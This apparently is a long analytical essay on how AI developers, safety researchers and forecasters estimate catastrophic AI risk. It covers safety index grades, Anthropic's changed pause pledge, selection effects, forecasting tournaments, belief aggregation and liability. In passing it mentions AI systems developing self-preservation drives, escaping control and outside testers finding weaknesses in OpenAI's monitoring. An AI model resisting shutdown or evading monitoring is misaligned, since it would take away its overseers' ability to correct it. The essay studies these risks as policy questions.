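Outsiders can check some of these beliefs. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very advanced AI, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table compares the 2026 scores reported in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* with those in the Future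 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). An A is worth 4 and an F 0.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The grades reflect fairly well on Anthropic's founders. Their company has the highest overall grade and leads in five of the six areas the experts graded, while OpenAI leads in risk assessment. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, but their company scores only slightly higher than Google.

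xAI does worst of the companies whose founders gave safety reasons. Musk spent years warning about DeepMind, yet his own company scores about a third as much. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. Safe Superintelligence is not among the nine companies.

The grades depend heavily on what a company publishes, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and its panel includes prominent critics of the industry such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger. That probably affects how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. eWeek points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

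A high safety ranking is not enough to support the founders' argument. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of 0.65 points over Google DeepMind into a lower probability of catastrophe. If Anthropic's true risk were 18 percent and everyone else's were 20, Anthropic would deserve the top ranking. But if it had an even chance of developing advanced AI first, its participation would lower the total risk by just one percentage point, before counting any effect of racing. No company scored above C− for existential safety, which covers preparations for the most extreme risks, and the reviewers called the attempts so far "entirely inadequate".

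### Does a new company speed up the others?

OpenAI was competing with DeepMind before it launched. On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to all of OpenAI's recruits, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless compared with Google and Facebook. Two months after the launch, he called for a "high sense of urgency" and a significant achievement within six to nine months.

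Musk had helped start OpenAI because he feared a reckless AI race, but he still thought the company was moving too slowly when he left its board in 2018. Joshua Achiam, who worked there, testified that Musk told the staff he was unhappy with their progress in overtaking DeepMind and wanted to go his own way to move faster, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Higher salaries alone don't prove that AI arrived sooner, because some of the money only moved researchers between laboratories, though it must also have drawn talented people from other fields. Product launches are stronger evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than three months later. Google had been developing similar models for years and would presumably have released one eventually, but it is hard to believe that ChatGPT had no effect on the date.

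Nobody can observe how fast Google would have moved without OpenAI, so we can't say whether the added competition raises risk by more than five points or by less than one. But OpenAI's founders had no good reason to assume it would add no risk. Their emails show them responding to DeepMind's speed, so they should have expected DeepMind to respond to theirs.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can be safer than its rivals by stopping when they would not. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level of capability before it had adequate safeguards, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

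Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

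The argument for founding the company is also an argument against pausing. In the example, if our company pauses, the rival wins the race and the risk rises from 15 percent back to 20. Anyone who accepted the argument as a reason to enter will find it hard to reject as a reason to continue, however dangerous the systems become. Every company that believes it is safer than a rival can make the same argument.

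Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes the lead is gone. If all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Most likely, neither situation will apply, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and some have poor safeguards. Anthropic may still choose to delay then, but the February policy doesn't oblige it to.

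The change weakens the case for Anthropic's existence if much of its advantage came from its willingness to stop. Suppose a company would bring a 10 percent risk with a pledge to pause and a 16 percent risk without one. If it has an even chance of being first, its presence lowers the total risk by five percentage points with the pledge and two without it, before counting any effect on the race. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn similar pledges, and called this "moving goalpost".

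Anthropic had some good reasons to doubt the old policy. In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) admits that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were out by the time the trials finished. The strongest level of security Anthropic had considered may also be impossible to reach without government help. A promise offers less protection than it appears to if the company can't keep it or can't tell when it applies. These problems are reasons to write a better trigger for pausing, but they don't show why the trigger should depend on competitors.

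### Can a careful leader change the rest of the industry?

The founders' best reply is that a company doesn't have to be first to make AI safer. It can do research that others use, set standards that others copy and show lawmakers what is practical. Suppose a rival that would have posed a 20 percent risk adopts the founders' methods, which lowers its risk to 12 percent. Even if the founders' company never comes first and the added competition raises the risk by five percentage points, the total is 17 percent, still lower than if the company had stayed out.

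Anthropic can point to some results. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its 2023 policy, and that some companies have since built filters like its own to stop people using AI to make biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. GovAI, an independent research centre, agrees that the companies' voluntary policies were a foundation for these laws. Anthropic's policy also seems to have worked inside the company, where staff built better safeguards before May 2025 because they had to meet its own standard.

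A frontier company also has an advantage in research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge the argument that methods tested on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones, and that capable AI may help with safety research. Studying the most advanced models requires access to them, and founding a company is one way to get it.

It is harder to know how much of this would have happened without Anthropic, because governments were pushing in the same direction. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Some of the similarity between the companies' frameworks may come from that request rather than Anthropic's example. Anthropic is also judging its own influence here, although it lists failures alongside successes. It had hoped its danger thresholds would help create agreement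 about the risks and lead governments to act, and it concedes that this mostly didn't happen.

A leader whom others copy can also lower the standard. When the developer with the best reputation for safety makes its pledge to pause depend on its competitors, they can cite that as a precedent, though they might have lowered their own standards without it. A company also has to stay near the front to keep its influence, and Amodei admits that this speeds up the field. The reply therefore works only if rivals copy the leader's safeguards more readily than they match its speed. So far they have copied the publication of safety policies, which requires little sacrifice. A binding limit that required a large sacrifice would be a much better test, but no company has yet persuaded its rivals to accept one.

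## Do pessimists select themselves into AI safety work?

People who think AI is very dangerous have more reason to work on making it safe than people who think it's harmless. The safety field's average estimate of the danger may therefore be too high, just as the average among builders may be too low.

The earlier calculation assumed a true risk of 10 percent. The 31 percent of people who put the risk below 5 percent went into building AI, and their estimates centred on about 2 percent. Suppose those who put it above 20 percent go into safety work. They make up 29 percent of the population, and their estimates centre on about 39 percent. The remaining 40 percent, whose estimates are closest to the truth, do something else, so a debate between builders and safety researchers would leave them out.

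The result depends heavily on the cut-off. Someone who cares a lot about human extinction could reasonably work on preventing it even if she puts the chance at 1 percent. With that cut-off, 95 percent of people would be willing to do safety work, and their estimates would centre on about 12 percent, barely above the true figure. As with builders, people also take the job for other reasons, which weakens the selection further.

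### A shortage of sceptical arguments

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that selection can affect arguments as well as people. People who fear AI have spent years looking for reasons why it is dangerous, often as their job at organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Hardly anyone is employed to look for reasons why it isn't. Sempere thought that estimates of a 70 or 80 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes were probably wrong.

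Suppose there are ten good reasons to raise an estimate of the risk and ten equally good reasons to lower it, and each changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. Researchers have so far found eight of the reasons to raise it and three of the reasons to lower it. A reader who starts at 10 percent and accepts all eleven arguments will end at 46 percent, even though every argument is sound and nobody has misled her. If she had heard all twenty, she would have ended at 10 percent.

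Sempere's critics reply that selection affects every widely held view, including the view that AI is safe. Machine-learning researchers far outnumber safety researchers, and they have financial and social reasons to argue that their work isn't dangerous. Anyone who dismisses the safety field's estimates because of selection should be equally suspicious of machine-learning researchers' estimates.

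The critics also say that showing that pessimists select themselves into the field doesn't refute their arguments. Someone who believes AI is dangerous will write a lot about it whether she is right or wrong, so writing a lot isn't a sign of bias. The critics add that after decades of public debate, readers can look up the objections and judge for themselves. This is a good reply when readers can check the argument, as they can with a proof or an experiment on an existing system. It is less convincing for predictions about systems that don't exist yet, because these depend heavily on how much weight each consideration deserves, and people may not have looked for some of the objections.

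Not all pessimists in AI safety were pessimists when they entered the field. Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist, helped found MIRI in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and only later decided that it was dangerous. But people who have joined MIRI since it became known for its pessimism probably shared that pessimism already.

### Do sceptics know less about AI safety?

If sceptics had never heard the arguments for concern, their low estimates would deserve less weight. Field examined this possibility in a survey that also compared industry with academia. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent replied. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

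The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overblown. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters are loose. Many of the correlations between beliefs were only around 0.3, so plenty of respondents must have held some of each view.

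Many respondents knew little about safety research. For example, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Respondents were also asked about "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

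Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. Some of the terms Field asked about came from people who feared AI, so familiarity with them partly reflects contact with the safety community. The relationship is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. The ten safety researchers in the sample, most of them from a fellowship that Field also attended, were much more worried than everyone else and knew the terms better, so they alone could have produced much of that relationship.

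Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised statistical model, were more likely to think AGI was too far away to worry about. Worried and unworried respondents each seem to know more about the subjects that interest them.

One part of the survey could have shown cause and effect. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. A longer course of reading might still change people's minds.

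### Four months of debate

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated various risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another, for which they could earn money. The table gives the median forecasts from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and AI figures from a summary it wrote with Rose Hadshar. A catastrophe here means that more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years.

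| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |

Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly on questions about the distant future, where they were unlikely to be proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried other participants were, as people might if most of their colleagues shared their fears.

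The format may have made persuasion harder. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalls waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates. Another commenter notes that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

The experts were not a random sample of people who study these risks. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism has made AI risk one of its main causes, so self-selection could explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, though it doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

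Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, experts gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7 percent. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, where the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. People who specialise in a technology may expect it to advance quickly, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen.

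The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, and a participant's accuracy didn't predict her estimates of long-term risk. So we can't yet tell from these results whose view of an AI catastrophe to trust.

In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

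### What forecasters expected in 2026

Experts and superforecasters now largely agree about how capable AI will become. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave a median probability of 80 percent that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Since the summer of 2025, superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's importance in 2040 about twice as much as experts had. The success of recent AI systems has probably changed their minds more than four months of argument did.

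Agreement about AI's power doesn't settle how dangerous it is. In the survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert's answer depended on how capable AI becomes by 2030:

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
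| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress means AI is only a capable assistant, while rapid progress means it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. An expert's overall estimate therefore depends partly on how much progress she expects, as the academic's and the founder's estimates did in the earlier example.

Even with rapid progress, the 2026 experts put the risk by 2100 slightly below the tournament's 12 percent. The newer panel includes economists, industry leaders and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. If pessimists were over-represented among the tournament's experts, we would expect a broader panel to give a lower figure. But four years had passed and the question had changed, so the comparison is only weak evidence of selection.

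Superforecasters can no longer simply be called the more optimistic group, because they thought a smaller AI disaster by 2050 was more likely than the experts did. But 70 percent of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58 percent of experts.

### When worried staff leave

Selection continues after people join a company, because those who become most worried have the strongest reason to leave. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Worried researchers have also left Anthropic, including Jacob Coxon in 2026.

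Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He told the *New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. That refusal is better evidence of sincere belief than a number given in an interview. He later estimated that the group working on AGI safety at OpenAI had shrunk from about 30 people to 16 within months, though this is not an official figure.

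Suppose the estimates of AI risk among a company's employees centre on 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and the most worried tenth resign. The centre falls to about 4.2 percent, so the typical employee's view hardly changes. But the share of employees who put the risk above 10 percent falls from 23 to 14 percent, and the company loses everyone who put it above 16 percent, who were the most likely to object to a dangerous release.

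Many people who leave one AI company join another. Leike, for example, moved to Anthropic the same month. Such moves don't change the industry's average risk estimate, but they can widen the differences between companies. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees, half of whom put the risk at 5 percent and half at 15 percent, so both companies average 10 percent. If 25 worried employees of the first company swap places with 25 less worried employees of the second, the averages become 7.5 and 12.5 percent. The public is then more exposed to the first company's optimism, even though no one has changed their mind or left the industry.

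It is unclear how much resignations have left AI companies with less worried staff. People also resign over pay, exhaustion or quarrels with managers, and those who warn publicly about danger get more attention than those who leave quietly. New recruits may be as worried as the people they replace. A company can also respond to a resignation by taking safety more seriously, and some former employees have more influence as public critics than they had inside. But a worried employee considering resignation should think about who would take her job, because a less worried replacement might make the company slightly more dangerous, even if leaving protects her conscience.

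### Builders and advisers

If both kinds of selection occur, they don't cancel out in practice, because the builders act on their own estimates. In the example that began this section, the builders' estimates centre on 2 percent and the safety researchers' on 39 percent. The midpoint between them in log-odds is about 10 percent, which is the true risk. But the builders still go ahead, because 2 percent is below the ten teams' threshold of 5 percent and the safety researchers' higher estimate doesn't stop them.

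Most safety researchers can only advise. They can test a system, publish what they find and brief politicians, but outside testers usually can't block a release. METR and Redwood Research could report weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, for example, but it was up to OpenAI to fix them. Some safety staff inside companies have more authority, though their employer can overrule them.

The selection of pessimists into safety work can even make the builders' error harder to correct, because a warning is weaker evidence if it comes from someone who would have given it anyway. Suppose safety researchers would warn about 90 percent of the systems that will cause a disaster and 30 percent of those that won't. A warning should then triple a developer's estimate of the odds of disaster, which is enough to stop even the boldest of the ten teams, as in the earlier example of an incident. If the researchers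 would instead warn about 80 percent of the harmless systems, a warning should raise that team's estimate only from 3 to 3.4 percent, and the team would go ahead. A developer who believes safety researchers are this pessimistic will ignore their warnings even if she is wrong about them.

Safety research can also help the builders directly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike and Amodei, published a method for training AI systems from people's judgments of their behaviour, partly to make AI safer. OpenAI later used the approach to make ChatGPT safer and more helpful, which also made it a better product.

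Advisers gain power when governments act on their advice. The median expert and the median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this didn't count as such a restriction because both models had already been released. A government that took its risk estimates only from safety researchers would inherit any bias in who enters the field, and could block systems worth having.

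## Whose estimate of the risk should define the right amount of it?

We could say that the ten teams took too much risk because the example assumed a true probability of 10 percent. Nobody knows the true probability for a real frontier system. Suppose three people put it at 1, 5 and 40 percent. If the system brings benefits worth 100 and a catastrophe does harm worth 2,000, as before, building it is worth 80 by the first estimate, nothing by the second and −700 by the third. Even if all three care about the same things, they will disagree about whether the developer is taking too much risk.

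### When everyone agrees for incompatible reasons

Economists often avoid taking sides by relying on the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is good for society if everyone prefers it. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, they can swap fruit and both be better off. Nobody has to decide whose taste is right, but beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0, so he fights only if he puts his chance of winning above 5/6. Both are that confident, so the duel is good by the Pareto principle, although their estimates can't both be right. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement of this kind has no moral force, even among perfectly rational people,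 because they agree on the choice but not on the reasons for it.

Advisers on AI could agree in the same way. Suppose the benefits of building are worth 100. One adviser thinks a catastrophe would do harm worth 2,000 but puts its probability at 1 percent, for an expected loss of 20. Another puts the probability at 40 percent but counts the harm as only 100, because he gives little weight to future generations, for an expected loss of 40. Both recommend building. But if we average their probabilities and their values, the expected loss is 20.5 percent of 1,050, or about 215, and building looks like a bad mistake.

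In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered people who agree on the probabilities. He showed that if they and their society all choose consistently, a society that respects unanimous preferences has to judge outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' well-being. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, found that when beliefs differ, no rule can respect every unanimous preference and stay consistent unless one person decides for everyone. We therefore can't use standard welfare economics to decide how much AI risk is too much until somebody chooses a probability.

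### Judging by every reasonable belief

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a way to judge some outcomes without deciding whose belief is right. In their example, Joe is 90 percent sure that a pillow has a natural filling, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it doesn't. They bet $100, cut the pillow open to find out, and agree that the winner will pay $50 for a new one. Each expects to gain $35. But the $100 only passes between them, so together they lose $50, whoever is right. Brunnermeier and colleagues call an outcome inefficient if it is inefficient under every reasonable belief, which normally means each person's belief and every weighted average of those beliefs.

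This criterion usually gives no answer about whether to build a frontier system. Nine of the ten teams put the risk above their 5 percent threshold, but the tenth puts it at 3 percent, so no one can call the decision to build inefficient under every reasonable belief. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a similar difficulty. Suppose that Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous and that finding a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society. The bet then loses $35 on average under Joe's belief and gains $85 under Bob's. When the criterion can't rank the options, they advise the government not to intervene in the market, which in AI would leave the decision to the most optimistic developer.

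The criterion works better against overplacement. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss motorists who agree on the average accident rate but each think that accidents happen to other people. A government can use the agreed average to judge a seat-belt law without knowing who will crash. Similarly, suppose that ten developers each put the risk from their own system at 2 percent and the risk from each of the other nine at 6 percent. Each wants to build, but each also believes that the ten risks add up to 56 percentage points, and any weighted average of their beliefs gives the same total. If benefits and harms add up, the ten systems together bring benefits worth 1,000 and expected harm worth 1,120, so having all ten build is worse than having none build, whichever developer is right about being the safest.

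That argument fails if even one developer thinks all ten systems are safe. It also can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. Brunnermeier and colleagues assume the government knows that some people's beliefs are distorted, but an AI developer with a low estimate of the risk may have better evidence.

### A test for bets

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) keeps the requirement that everyone involved must prefer a change, and adds that there must be some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. A bet on next year's oil price fails the second requirement because no single probability makes both sides of the bet profitable.

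Their example of a start-up passes the test. Agnes gives her company a 90 percent chance of making a $10 million profit, and Barry gives it only 30 percent. He still puts up the $1 million it needs in return for half the profit, because his expected gain is $0.8 million. Agnes doesn't want to risk her own money and would want the deal even if she shared his estimate, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

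If Agnes's company built frontier AI, she and Barry would not be the only people involved. Gilboa and colleagues count people as involved if they would be better or worse off in at least one possible future, which for an AI catastrophe means nearly everyone alive. Building fails the test if even one of them would rather the company didn't build. A ban also fails, because Agnes objects to it.

The requirement of a shared belief adds little protection here, because it can be any belief, even one that nobody holds, and almost everyone would favour a system that was certain to be safe and to make them rich. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that a bet which fails their test could pass if the model also included a future in which the bet brought everyone eternal bliss. This weakness matters for AI because some people expect it to bring something close to that. Gilboa and colleagues allow beliefs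 that nobody holds because, when people disagree, some of them must be wrong, and then all of them might be. By the same reasoning, the true risk from the ten teams' system could be higher than the highest estimate, 18 percent.

Gilboa and colleagues intend the test for trades between willing parties. They note that a country has to decide for everyone at once whether to use nuclear power, and that averaging people's beliefs and values is a natural way to make such decisions. In this respect, frontier AI is more like nuclear power than like a start-up.

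### Which average?

The arithmetic mean of 1, 5 and 40 percent is about 15 percent. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the three odds together, taking the cube root and converting the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the log-odds, and it gives about 6.6 percent. The table shows how the two methods respond to extreme estimates:

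| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 40% | 15.3% | 6.6% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 40% | 15.0% | 1.5% |
| 1%, 5%, 80% | 28.7% | 11.4% |
| 0.12%, 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

The last row uses the estimates of the sceptical and worried groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller project, which ran in April and May 2023. With a threshold of 5 percent, the arithmetic mean would rule out building and the geometric mean would allow it.

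A single very low estimate can pull the geometric mean down dangerously far. When the optimist in the table goes from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, roughly Yann LeCun's figure, the pooled estimate falls by more than three quarters. Suppose one engineer gives a bridge an even chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it one chance in a billion. The geometric mean is about 0.003 percent, but nobody should cross. If one engineer is right and we have no idea which, the correct estimate is the arithmetic mean, 25 percent. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean.

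The geometric mean handles new evidence better than the arithmetic mean because the result is the same whether people revise their estimates before or after we pool them. If an incident triples everyone's odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean of the first three estimates rises to 17.5 percent either way. The arithmetic mean is 28 percent if people revise first and 35 percent if we pool first.

Gilboa and colleagues (2004) give a theoretical argument for the arithmetic mean. They require society to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities, so the requirement doesn't apply to the duel. They prove that society's probability must then be a weighted arithmetic average of its members' probabilities. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, so a society could satisfy it by giving all the weight to one person.

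### When should disagreement change someone's mind?

Averaging can also go wrong when people agree. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people may give the same probability only because they have different private information. Suppose two developers both put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent, and then each finds a different flaw that triples the odds. Each now estimates about 3 percent, so the average is also about 3 percent and both build. If they shared their findings, both would estimate about 8 percent and stop.

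They might get there just by comparing estimates. If each knows that the other started at 1 percent and reasons well, each can infer from the other's estimate of 3 percent that the other has seen something worrying too. Aumann's theorem, that rational people who know one another's estimates can't disagree, relies on inferences like this one. Both developers end up well above the estimates they compared, so taking someone else's estimate into account doesn't always mean moving towards it.

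The theorem assumes common priors, meaning that people would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. Suppose instead that one developer starts at 0.1 percent and the other at 10 percent. After they share both flaws, the first estimates 0.9 percent and the second 50 percent. Neither has reasoned badly, and more conversation won't resolve the disagreement unless one of them can give the other a reason to change their starting estimate.

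A developer who disagrees with her critics should first find out why. If they have evidence that she lacks, she should move her estimate towards theirs. If both sides have the same evidence and equally good records, she has no more reason to think they misread it than that she did, so it is sensible to meet them halfway. If they started from different assumptions, Aumann's theorem gives her no reason to move, but she should still ask where her own assumptions came from. People who started with a higher estimate of the risk may have chosen other work, and if so, her colleagues' agreement with her is poor evidence that she is right.

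In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptical and worried groups spent weeks considering each other's arguments. The journalist Dylan Matthews argues that if they had disagreed because they lacked information or contact with opposing views, their beliefs would have moved much further than they did. If he is right, a pooled estimate of AI risk is mostly a compromise between the views people started with, and we shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

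### Should the people exposed to the risk decide?

A patient can refuse an operation even if her surgeon is much better at estimating the risk. Similarly, a developer who correctly puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent may have no right to impose it on people who refuse it. On this view, a developer takes too much risk when it takes more than the people exposed would accept, and nobody has to settle the true probability first.

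Bostrom and colleagues imagine a project that any of three people could carry out. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. They suggest that a vote of everyone affected might be morally better than a vote of the three, though they leave the question open. They add that a wider vote may also be more accurate, since it would include people who lack the means to carry out the project only because they judged it a bad idea. In the example of the ten teams, those people would include the ninety groups that could have entered the field but stayed out.

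Brunnermeier and colleagues would do almost the opposite and judge harm to others by the beliefs of the person who causes it. By that standard, the pillow bet is still objectionable, because each man expects the other to lose more than he gains. But a developer who sincerely put the risk at 1 percent could go ahead however frightened everyone else was. This rule may be reasonable for small bets between adults, but it is hard to accept for a catastrophe, because the people who would suffer most from the developer's mistake would have no say in the decision.

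However, letting the people exposed to the risk decide could block large benefits. If the true risk is 1 percent, society loses 80 by refusing the system in the example. If everyone had to consent, one person could refuse on behalf of eight billion, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. A majority vote avoids that problem but loses some of the appeal of consent, because it imposes the risk on a minority that refused it. Children and future generations can't vote under either rule. People are also exposed to the consequences of not building. A patient may go without a cure that AI might have found, even if she voted to build the system.

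A compromise would be to let the public decide how much risk is acceptable and have experts estimate how likely an AI system is to escape control. Voters know how much danger they would accept for a given benefit, but most have no special knowledge of the probability. Somebody would still have to choose the experts, though, and a panel of AI developers would probably give a lower estimate than a panel of safety researchers.

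Some people may object to how the gains are divided, which a government can change. The household in Chen's model, for example, may oppose an AI breakthrough because it would end up poorer. Suppose the breakthrough raises total consumption from 100 to 150, but the household's consumption falls from 80 to 60 while that of AI's owners rises from 20 to 90. The government could tax the owners 40, waste half of it, and still bring the household back to 80 while leaving the owners with 50. Chen argues that with explosive growth, even very wasteful transfers would work. But the household would have to trust the government to pay, and later payments can't compensate people killed in a catastrophe.

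## Do liability and risk taxes still work when developers underestimate the risk?

Economists' usual remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. A developer that expects to pay for a catastrophe counts the public's losses as its own, so nobody needs to tell it how careful to be. But it weighs that liability by its own estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A developer that thinks its system is almost certainly safe may see even a $100 billion liability as a small risk.

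### How much care does an optimist take?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law applies strict liability to such activities because they can badly hurt other people even with reasonable precautions.

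The economist Steven Shavell and others have shown that strict liability leads companies to take the right amount of care if they are rational, know the risk and can pay for the harm. As Trout explains, a company then adds precautions until the next one would cost as much as the harm it prevents.

Suppose a developer that spends *x* on safety leaves a catastrophe probability of *π*₀*e*^(−*kx*). Here *π*₀ is the probability without any safety spending, and *k* measures how quickly spending lowers it. A catastrophe does harm *L*. The best choice for society minimises spending plus expected harm,

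*x* + *π*₀*e*^(−*kx*)*L*.

An extra dollar prevents *kπ*₀*e*^(−*kx*)*L* of expected harm, so the developer should stop spending when that equals one dollar. The remaining probability is then 1/(*kL*). If the developer estimates the risk at only a fraction *b* of its true value, it stops when the remaining probability is 1/(*bkL*), which is 1/*b* times the best level. For example, a developer that estimates the risk at one-fifth of its true value leaves five times the best level.

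For example, let the risk without safety spending be 10 percent and the harm $100 billion, and let every $700 million or so of spending halve the risk:

| Share of the true risk that the developer believes | Safety spending | True remaining risk | Society's loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500% | $3.9 billion | 0.2% | $0.8 billion |
| 100% | $2.3 billion | 1% | 0 |
| 50% | $1.6 billion | 2% | $0.3 billion |
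| 20% | $0.7 billion | 5% | $2.4 billion |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | $6.7 billion |

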